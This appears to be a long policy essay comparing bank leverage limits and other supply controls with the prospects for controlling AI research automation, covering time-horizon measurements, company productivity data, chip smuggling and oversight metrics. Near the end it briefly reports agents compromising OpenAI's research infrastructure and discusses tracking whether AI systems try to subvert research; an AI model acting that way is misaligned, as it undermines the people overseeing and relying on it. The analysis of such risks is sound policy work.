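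## Leverage limits in finance

Unlike export controls and gun laws, leverage limits mostly restrict how much people may borrow, not who may borrow.

### How leverage spreads losses

A firm's leverage, *L*, is its assets divided by its capital. When the assets lose a fraction *x* of their value, the debts stay the same, so the capital falls by a fraction *Lx*.

The loss also raises the firm's leverage. To return to *L*, the firm has to sell assets and repay debt with the money. It still has 1 − *x* of its original assets, but its remaining capital can support only 1 − *Lx* of them. The difference is what it has to sell, as a share of its original assets:

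*sales = (L − 1)x*

Here is what happens to two firms when their assets fall by 2%.

| | Leverage of 25 | Leverage of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the fall | 100 | 100 |
| Capital before the fall | 4 | 10 |
| Assets after the fall | 98 | 98 |
| Capital after the fall | 2 | 8 |
| Assets the firm can hold at its old leverage | 50 | 80 |
| Assets it has to sell | 48 | 18 |

Adrian and Shin (2008) explain in *Liquidity and Leverage* that if buyers are scarce, such sales push prices down, which weakens the firm again and leads to more sales. If the first firm's sales lower prices by another 1%, its remaining 50 of assets lose 0.5, and it has to sell 12 more. Other firms that own the same assets also lose money, even if they borrowed little and never did business with the first one.

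The process also works in reverse. A firm that keeps its leverage at 10 responds to a 1% rise in prices by borrowing to buy 9% more assets, which can push prices up further.

The economist John Geanakoplos describes a pattern he calls the leverage cycle. In good times, lenders accept small down payments, so optimistic buyers can borrow more and bid up prices. After alarming news, lenders demand larger down payments just when buyers have lost money, and even firms with moderate debts may have to sell. Riskier American mortgages followed this pattern. Among the half of borrowers who put down the least, the average down payment fell from 13% in 2000 to 2.7% in mid-2006, when house prices peaked.

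In his talk *Managing the Leverage Cycle*, Geanakoplos argued that leverage was central to the financial crisis. In his account, such a crisis can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. A borrower weighs the risk of losing its own capital but has little reason to consider how its forced sales would affect others, which is the main argument for a legal limit.

### Margin requirements

Before 1934, Americans could buy shares with as little as 5% of their own money, according to Time's *Stock Market Margins*. That is leverage of 20. Loans to investors reached an estimated 10% of the stock market's value in the late 1920s, as Kwan (2000) notes in *Margin Requirements as a Policy Tool?*

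After the crash of 1929, many politicians blamed borrowed money for the boom and the collapse. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to limit loans for buying securities. According to *Margin Rules and Margin Trading* (Chen, He and Wei, 2024), Congress wanted to restrain credit in the stock market, protect investors from excessive debt, and reduce the price swings that forced sales cause.

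The Fed sets the initial margin, the fraction of a stock's price that investors must pay themselves. At today's 50%, someone who buys $100 of stock can borrow at most $50, so their leverage starts at 2 at most. Stock exchanges and brokers set a lower maintenance margin, usually at least 25%, that applies while the investor holds the stock. In Kwan's example, an investor who borrows the full $50 doesn't have to add money until the stock falls to about $67, when their leverage is 4. If they can't pay, the broker may sell the stock, so the rule limits forced sales but doesn't prevent them.

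For forty years the Fed adjusted the initial margin often, raising it to restrain speculation and lowering it to encourage credit. Federal Reserve records show that it was 40% from 1937 to 1945 and 100% for about a year from January 1946, which ruled out new borrowing. In 1958 the Fed changed it three times, from 70% to 50%, back to 70% and then to 90%. It has been 50% since January 1974.

The first rules covered only brokers, so investors could borrow from banks instead. The Fed extended the limits to banks in 1936, to other lenders in 1968 and to Americans borrowing abroad in 1971. Congress also closed gaps in the drug precursor laws one source at a time. Some gaps in the leverage limits remain because investors can find substitutes for a restricted loan even more easily than illicit drug makers can for cold medicine. An investor can buy shares with a home equity loan or use futures, which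 are contracts whose value follows the stock market. In 2000, an investor could control about $100,000 of a share index by depositing $6,750, a leverage ratio of nearly 15 to 1.

Perhaps for this reason, most of the studies Kwan reviewed found that changes in margin requirements had little lasting effect on share prices or volatility. His own test, on data from 1971 to 1999, found that share prices tended to rise before borrowing did. Kupiec (1997), in *Margin Requirements, Volatility, and Market Integrity*, found no undisputed evidence that the Fed could control volatility through margin requirements. However, the Fed often raised margins because it was worried about speculation, so a simple comparison of volatility under high and low margins may understate their effect.

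The rules did constrain some investors. *Margin Requirements and the Security Market Line* (Jylhä, 2018) used the Fed's 22 changes to margin requirements to show that tighter limits reduced the extra return investors could expect from riskier shares. The theory is that investors who want high returns but cannot borrow buy riskier shares instead, which raises the price of those shares and lowers their expected return. A limit on leverage can thus change the kind of risk people take as well as the amount.

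### Risk-weighted capital

A 50% requirement would be impractical for banks, which fund most of their lending with deposits, so bank supervisors set a much lower minimum ratio of capital to assets. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, adopted its first minimum in 1988, requiring banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Rich countries' government bonds had a weight of zero, home mortgages 50% and most business loans 100%.

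Suppose a bank has 50 in government bonds, 40 in mortgages and 10 in business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 10 = 30, so it needs only 2.4 in capital and can have leverage of almost 42.

Weighting assets by risk is sensible if the weights are right, because a bank full of safe bonds needs less protection than one full of risky loans. But if an asset with a low weight turns out to be dangerous, the bank holds very little capital against it. Later rules let large banks estimate some risks with their own models, which gave them a way to lower their capital requirements.

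The Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014) states that, before the 2008 crisis, many banks built up excessive leverage while their risk-weighted ratios still looked strong. Markets then forced them to cut their leverage quickly, which pushed asset prices down further.

Wall Street's investment banks were highly leveraged and outside the main bank capital rules. In November 2005, Lehman Brothers had capital of about 4% of its assets. Adrian and Shin studied Lehman and four rivals and found that their leverage rose when their assets grew and fell when their assets shrank. Household leverage instead falls when house prices rise, because most homeowners don't borrow more in response.

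In a later paper, *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014), Adrian and Shin connected this behaviour to the banks' own risk estimates. Leverage was higher when measured risk was lower. A calm market makes assets look safe, so a firm that follows its risk model borrows more during a boom and has to cut back sharply when the boom ends. Risk-weighted capital rules can have the same flaw if their weights depend on recent experience.

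### The Basel III leverage ratio

The Basel Committee's answer was to add a second limit that ignores risk. Its leverage ratio is the inverse of leverage as defined above:

*leverage ratio = tier 1 capital / total exposure*

Tier 1 capital is mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. It must be at least 3% of the bank's exposure, so exposure can be at most about 33 times capital. The bank in the example above would need capital of 3 instead of 2.4.

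The committee called the leverage ratio a "backstop". In ordinary times the risk-weighted rule should be stricter, and the leverage ratio should catch banks whose assets only look safe. The committee announced the ratio in 2010, tested it from 2013 and planned to make it a binding minimum in 2018. Some countries set stricter requirements. *The leverage ratio risk taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2018) mentions 4% in the Netherlands and a British requirement with a part that rises during credit booms. The United States required 5% of its largest banking groups and 6% of the insured banks they owned.

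Supervisors can enforce such limits because leverage is fairly easy to measure. Assets and debts are both measured in money. Banks already keep accounts for their investors and tax authorities, outside auditors check those accounts, and a bank that misreports can lose its licence. Reviewers of virus experiments have nothing similar, and it is unclear whether AI research automation has a comparable unit.

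Even so, banks have found ways to hide leverage. Before 2008 some kept mortgage securities in separate companies that did not appear on their balance sheets, then had to rescue those companies when investors stopped lending to them. After Lehman's bankruptcy, an examiner found that in 2008 the bank had recorded some short-term loans as sales, which removed about $50 billion of assets from its accounts at the end of a quarter.

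The Basel leverage ratio is more complicated than its formula suggests. Exposure includes derivatives, certain loans backed by securities, and promises to lend that are not yet on the balance sheet. Banks generally cannot subtract collateral or guarantees, and they cannot offset loans against deposits. The rules for counting derivatives alone take up several pages of the standard. The result also depends on when a bank measures its exposure. Some European banks whose ratio depended on quarter-end figures cut their short-term lending for a few days around those dates.

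### Risk-taking and the strain of March 2020

A leverage limit that treats all assets alike can encourage banks to hold riskier ones. If the limit is tight and a bank needs the same capital for a government bond as for a business loan, the bank has a reason to choose the loan, which pays more.

Acosta-Smith and colleagues tested this concern with a theoretical model and data on European banks. They found that banks constrained by the ratio took somewhat more risk, but the extra capital more than made up for it, so highly leveraged banks became less likely to get into trouble. However, most of the data came from years when the ratio had been announced but was not yet required.

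A harder test came in March 2020, when the pandemic caused investors around the world to sell US government bonds, known as Treasuries, to raise cash. Treasuries usually gain value in a panic, but so many investors were selling that the market stopped working properly. Most of the dealers who normally buy from investors belonged to large banks. Every bond a dealer bought added to its banking group's exposure, and many bankers and officials thought the leverage ratio discouraged dealers from buying more. The Fed bought hundreds of billions of dollars of Treasuries within weeks.

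American regulators then let large banks temporarily leave Treasuries and deposits at the Fed out of the supplementary leverage ratio. The Fed did this first for banking groups, and in May 2020 the agencies offered the banks within those groups the same relief, to last until 31 March 2021. regreport.info's *Big banks offered chance to shave elements from supplementary leverage ratio* (2020) records a dissent by Martin Gruenberg, a board member of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. He argued that a severe downturn was the wrong time to reduce the capital of the most important banks, and that regulators should instead stop them from paying dividends or buying back shares.

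The episode does not clearly show that the ratio was too strict. Dealers also cut back because volatile prices raised the risk estimates from their own models. Some of the largest sellers were hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions) that had bought Treasuries almost entirely with borrowed money. The same events could therefore support looser limits for banks or tighter ones for hedge funds. The big banks survived, but governments supported the economy so heavily that the banks' capital was not fully tested.

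### Borrowing outside the banks

Tighter limits on banks can shift business to their competitors. ICMA, a trade association for the bond market, predicted that the leverage ratio would push some lending against securities to firms outside the regulated banking sector. It expected these firms to take the most profitable business and leave a gap in ordinary government bond trading. ICMA's members had an interest in looser rules, but its reasoning is sound, and business had long been moving outside the banks. Before the 2008 crisis, Adrian and Shin estimated that the combined balance sheets of investment banks and hedge funds were more than half the size of commercial banks'.

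Even a small, lightly regulated firm can cause trouble. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, was small compared with the financial system, but it had borrowed more than 25 times its capital when its bets failed in 1998. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a rushed sale of its assets would harm other firms, and persuaded a group of banks to rescue it.

Supervisors can regulate hedge funds indirectly, through the licensed banks and brokers that lend to them. These lenders are a kind of chokepoint, but the approach depends on their knowing how much a customer has borrowed elsewhere. Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, used derivatives from several banks to bet on a handful of shares. The derivatives let it avoid the 50% margin rule, and no bank knew the size of its total position. When the shares fell in March 2021, the banks rushed to sell and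 together lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

Investors can also get round a margin rule by combining loans that are each permitted. Chen and colleagues describe a short seller, who borrows a share and sells it in the hope of buying it back for less. The short seller must deposit a margin with the broker but may borrow that money from a bank, because the law treats the bank's loan as serving a different purpose. A single lender could not legally make both loans.

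### Loosening the American limits

Leverage limits are hardest to defend in good times, when losses are rare, measured risk is low, and the limits appear to be holding back useful lending. By the 1980s many American policymakers thought margin requirements were obsolete, as Chen and colleagues recount, and in the 1990s the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, led a broader push for deregulation. The Fed left the requirement at 50% throughout the technology stock bubble. Kwan reported in March 2000 that margin loans had reached 1.58% of the market's value, the highest share in 29 years but still far below the level of the 1920s.

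The extra leverage requirement for America's largest banks faced similar pressure. In November 2025 regulators replaced the fixed 5% and 6% standards with a smaller addition to the 3% minimum. The addition is half of a surcharge based on how much damage the group's failure could do to the financial system. A group with a 2% surcharge now has to meet a ratio of 4%. For the insured banks inside these groups, the total cannot exceed 4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). The rule took effect on 1 April 2026, and banks could adopt it from January.

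The case for the change is that the ratio had often become the limit that constrained banks most, rather than a backstop, and this discouraged them from trading Treasuries. This reasoning appears in a Fed staff memo, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025). The memo estimates that the new rule would cut the capital requirements of the largest banking groups by only $13 billion, or less than 2%. It would cut requirements for the banks inside those groups by $219 billion, but nearly all of that capital would have to stay in the group because the parent companies would still have to meet their own requirements.

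Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the rule. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) doubted that a parent company would always help its bank, citing Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 and whose parent did not help it. The $219 billion reduction was 28% of the requirement for the insured banks, which hold the deposits that the government guarantees. Most Treasury trading takes place elsewhere in the group. Barr also expected banks to use up the extra room in normal times, leaving none for a crisis. Lisa Cook (2025), another governor, opposed the rule because of the reduction at the insured banks.

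What happened to Silicon Valley Bank is also a good argument for a limit that doesn't depend on how risky a bank's assets are judged to be. The bank had invested heavily in long-term government-backed securities, which were very unlikely to default but lost much of their value when interest rates rose. The staff acknowledged in their memo that some securities with a risk weight of zero may not be entirely safe.

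Stephen Miran (2025), a governor who supported the rule, wanted to go further and permanently exclude Treasuries and deposits at the Fed from the ratio. Barr (2025) had already argued against this in June in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal*, warning that other countries would do the same for their own government debt and that banks around the world would end up with less capital. The final rule kept these assets in the ratio.

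Regulators eased the rules for small banks too. Community banks can choose to meet a single leverage ratio instead of the risk-weighted rules, which takes much less calculation. A 2026 change opened this option to 348 more of them and left only 60 ineligible, according to *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* (Walker, 2026).

In October 2026 the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that large banks were using their new capacity to hold more Treasuries, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*. The regulators had hoped for this, but it does not answer Barr's objection, because a bank that fills the extra room with bonds now will have less room when everyone else wants to sell.

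## When such controls have worked, and how AI research automation compares

Leverage limits have lasted for decades even though credit is plentiful and borrowers can often find another lender. Controls on machine tools leaked badly, although only a few companies made the best machines. A scarce input helps, but other things also decide whether an upstream control works. The regimes suggest seven conditions:

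- the harm requires an input that is scarce and hard to replace;
- there are few suppliers, and they apply the same rules;
- officials can see the activity;
- they can tell harmful uses from ordinary ones;
- they can measure a quantity and set a limit on it;
- a warning leaves enough time to act before the harm;
- those who comply get something worthwhile in return.

| Regime | Scarce input | Few suppliers, same rules | Visible activity | Clear line | Measurable quantity | Time to act | Bargain |
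|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Until about the 1980s | Mostly | At declared plants | Partly, by enrichment level | SWU and kilograms | A year at best | Yes, the NPT |
| Machine tools | No | No | Until resale | No | Axes and accuracy | Little | No |
| Chipmaking equipment | EUV yes, DUV less so | Three countries, with disputes | Mostly | By chip generation | Yes | Years | Not for China |
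| Drug precursors | Briefly | No | Legal sales only | Weak | Amount sold | None, the harm is constant | No |
| Synthetic DNA | For now | Large firms only | Orders, not desktop machines | Sequence and customer | Length of order | Unclear | Federal grants |
| Know-how | No | No | Rarely | Disputed | No | None after release | Weak |
| Gain-of-function research | No | One main funder | Proposals | Disputed | No | Before the experiment | Federal grants |
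| Homemade guns | No longer | Kit sellers only | Sales only | Disputed | No | Very little | No |
| Bank leverage | No | Largely | Yes, in the accounts | Not needed | Yes | Days to years | A banking licence |

None of these regimes meets all seven conditions. The ban on selling EUV machines to China relies on scarcity and on cooperation among three governments, so it can work without China's consent. The NPT and bank capital rules rely more on measurement and a bargain. Controls that had neither scarcity nor a bargain, such as those on gun files and published code, mostly delayed the spread of what they restricted.

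A condition can also stop holding, as when improvements in ordinary manufacturing ended the scarcity of centrifuges. Desktop machines may likewise end the scarcity of synthetic DNA. The marks in the table are rough judgements. The conditions come from these same nine cases, so they are useful as a checklist but remain untested as a theory.

### What AI systems now do in AI research

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

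Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training a model for such work is harder because nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers.

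OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) states that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) raises that median to $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000.

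The agents also succeeded more often. In October they completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that runs models for users (25%). These rates are estimates. For the September report, an AI system judged whether each session had succeeded, and OpenAI left out unclear cases.

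OpenAI's agents fall just short of a 50% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's time horizon for the best public models is 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a far wider gap at 80% reliability. Naam's ratios imply that, at that reliability, OpenAI's agents can handle only about 12 minutes of real research work and Google's about 9 minutes, compared with 26.7 hours projected from benchmark scores. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Researchers probably also give agents messier work than a tester would choose, but a company that wants to automate research has to automate that messy work.

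Anthropic let METR's staff look more closely, and they spent eleven weeks there, until late October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

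*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's own measurements are more dramatic, but many count activity instead of progress. According to Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024. On one optimisation task, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to achieve about a fourfold one.

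Writing eight times as much code does not necessarily produce eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, who examined what the figure implies, notes that other kinds of work can limit the gain. If researchers spend half their time on tasks that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding would at most double their useful output. The rest of the extra code would have to be of little value, unless AI also sped up those other tasks.

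Surveys have similar problems. When Anthropic published a survey suggesting that Mythos had made staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question staff had been given and how long they had spent on it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the company's evidence did not establish this.

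Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research has changed quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributed the large gains in Mythos Preview to human research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible.

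If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Algorithmic research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally,

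*rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)*

Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. If progress grows with the square root of labour when experimental computing power is unchanged, that increase requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. The similarity of these estimates is only weak evidence for them, because the first depends on the assumed square-root relationship and the second on people's impressions.

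AI has probably accelerated research at one leading company, at least on well-specified tasks. The size of the effect is uncertain, and agents still do little of the high-level planning.

### Computing power as a chokepoint

Automated research needs chips to run both the agents and their experiments. Those chips come from a concentrated industry. ASML makes the essential lithography machines, TSMC makes most of the processors, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with those processors.

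Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. Researchers already track such sites through satellite images and building permits. In this respect AI is easier to monitor than centrifuge enrichment.

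The amount of smuggling gives some idea of how well chip controls work. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the time, the US agency that enforces export controls had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. That December, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner over exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors in the same investigation said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

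The median estimate is not far below the 200,000 AI chips that an American official thought Huawei could make in 2025, so smuggling mattered to China, but the number smuggled was small compared with the millions of chips Nvidia sells each year. Leaked chips also do less damage than leaked weapons-grade uranium. Twenty kilograms of highly enriched uranium may be enough for a bomb, whereas a smuggled crate of chips adds computing power only in proportion to the number of chips in it. An imperfect control still reduces the danger from automated research if that danger grows with the number of chips, but leaks matter much more if a modest number is enough to start a self-improving loop.

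Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting data centres in places such as Malaysia. Only the user's instructions and the results cross the border, so customs officers have no chips to inspect.

Better algorithms also weaken the chokepoint, by reducing the computing power needed to train a capable model. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones. It reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the first American limits. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, and a fixed threshold would soon fail to cover models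 as capable as the ones it was written for.

However, a company with more chips can use the same tricks and stay ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a limit on reaching a particular capability faster than they reduce the advantage of having the most computing power. AI research automation could weaken such limits even faster, since one of its main purposes is to find better algorithms, whereas centrifuges don't reduce the amount of enrichment a bomb requires.

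Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, remove another obstacle. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason step by step, under a licence that allows almost any use. No government can recall published weights, but anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model to do research still needs the chips to run them.

Published weights matter most if a government restricts the leading companies. If the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind, a pause in the United States alone might last only a few months before somebody else had an equivalent model, and anyone might then be able to download one. This is the problem of foreign availability again, and controls on chips reduce it only to the extent that they keep foreign developers behind.

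### Inside the company

Few firms are at the frontier, so a regulator would have few to watch. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models of only four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Some Chinese companies also matter, but American officials cannot inspect them.

Exporters and DNA suppliers make their checks when they ship goods or fill orders. An AI company that uses its own model in its own research does neither, so it has no equivalent point at which to check. METR gained access because the companies agreed. Anthropic also decided what the public could read, and said its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Redacting is convenient for Anthropic, but publishing the details would be a real problem, because a detailed account of how to automate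 research would help others do it.

A regulator cannot distinguish AI research tools from ordinary programming tools by their capabilities. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, but an AI agent that repairs a shop's website can also debug a training run. A ban on AI systems capable of AI research would cover most of the programming tools that businesses now use.

A rule could instead depend on who uses the agent and for what. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. So a company can tell afterwards how it used its agents, and a regulator could treat decisions about what to study differently from bug fixes. But the regulator would have to trust the company's logs or find a way to check them. Japanese officials who trusted Toshiba Machine's paperwork approved the export of machines for making submarine propellers.

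Limits on individual training runs would also miss much of the activity. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a small share to the final training of released models. Automated research would add more experiments, none of which would need to be large.

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on. Reinforcement learning fell sharply, so a company can slow this work within days if it wants to. A restriction the following month provided unusually direct evidence that researchers switch to other models when some are restricted. On 7 August, OpenAI limited its Astra models to more secure facilities because early evidence suggested they had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week,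 the computing power that researchers devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers shifted enough chips to other models to offset about 85% of that decline, and total use fell by only about 2%.

Astra's restrictions were meant to protect a particular model and may have done that well, but they did not slow research as a whole. A government that restricted only the most capable models could expect researchers to respond in the same way, by switching to other models, much as drug producers switched to precursors the law did not yet cover. A cap on total computing power would leave less room for substitution, but it would also restrict ordinary customers' services, which run on the same chips.

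### Could AI have a breakout time?

A breakout time for AI might be the time a company needs to get from its present systems to fully automated research. Governments could then ask for a certain amount of warning, as American negotiators asked for a year in Iran's case.

Calculating such a time would require a unit like the SWU, which always represents the same amount of effort. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such unit. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature, a point on a benchmark may represent a large or small gain in ability.

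Time horizons look more promising because they are measured in hours, but the same proportional increase can be much harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

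METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

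If full automation requires agents that can complete a year's work (about 2,000 hours) with a 50% success rate, and the length of task agents can complete at that rate keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the projected date of full automation depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, from METR's tasks | 6.2 | 22 months |
| 2 hours, close to OpenAI's results on real work | 10 | 36 months |

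Either time could be badly wrong. Progress on real work may be slower than on benchmarks, as Naam argues, or acceleration could shorten the doubling time. A year-long task may also be the wrong threshold, because nobody can specify the capability at which AI research would run without people, whereas enrichment analysts know fairly well how much uranium a weapon needs.

Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this point imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. This threshold is easier to observe than the distance to full automation, but it gives less warning because nobody can measure the acceleration until it has happened.

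Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. A company can measure some of these fairly easily, such as its number of researchers, the share of its research budget spent on computing power instead of people, and how it divides that computing power among uses. Others concern control, such as how often AI systems make high-stakes decisions, what permissions they have, and whether they have tried to subvert the research.

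The second group is meant to track what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by leaving detailed logs and freeing researchers to check them. If AI systems were making more important decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in the systems' work, a regulator would have reason to worry even without knowing how close full automation was. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Bank supervisors have long used confidential data in much the same way.

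More data may not produce agreement. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expected rapid automation and experts who expected a plateau had different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same evidence could fit both views. If the number of experiments rises sharply, one expert may see the start of a self-improving loop, while another expects the work that agents cannot do to become the new bottleneck. Toner and colleagues also warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were in use.

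The events of November 2026 support part of this warning. METR's assessment of Anthropic persuaded many people to expect faster progress, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so data can change minds. Sixteen days later, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that such forecasts were far too fast. The two sides were looking at different companies and measures, and common definitions would at least show whether they disagreed about the facts.

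Time may be short if the faster forecasts are right. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. The American one-year target for Iran relied on inspectors in the plants and an agreement that set out what Iran could do, and AI research has no such inspectors or agreement.

### What companies and countries would get in return

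Banks accept capital rules partly because their competitors face the same ones and partly because a banking licence is valuable. AI companies have a similar interest in a common rule, because a company that slows the automation of its research while others don't risks falling behind. Toner and colleagues expect this pressure to make companies automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects.

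In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down, as Kahn reported, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown, according to Brinsa. OpenAI has nevertheless kept its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These statements suggest that the companies would tolerate a rule that also bound their rivals, but not that they are ready to slow down alone.

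Governments are harder to satisfy. Most countries that joined the NPT gave up a weapon they did not much want, but a country that gave up AI research automation would also lose the better products, new medicines and stronger defences it promises. China in particular gains nothing from a control that preserves an American lead, just as the Soviet Union saw little benefit in the Baruch Plan.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

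Defenders of the analogy mostly apply it to computing power. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects might eventually need an agency like the IAEA, which could track computing power and energy use. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium. They also expect a form of deterrence in which rival states would sabotage any project that seemed close to overwhelming AI superiority.

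In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against trying to stop AI from spreading. They think controls on its spread would be hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Such controls would also concentrate the technology in a few hands, and a single leak could defeat them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather focus on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse.

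The nuclear record only partly supports their objection. Enrichment technology leaked repeatedly despite controls, but the control system as a whole survived. However, few countries built weapons probably mainly because most governments that could build a bomb did not want one enough, whereas nearly every AI company wants faster research. The analogy is therefore stronger for supply, because chips resemble a controlled material, than for demand.

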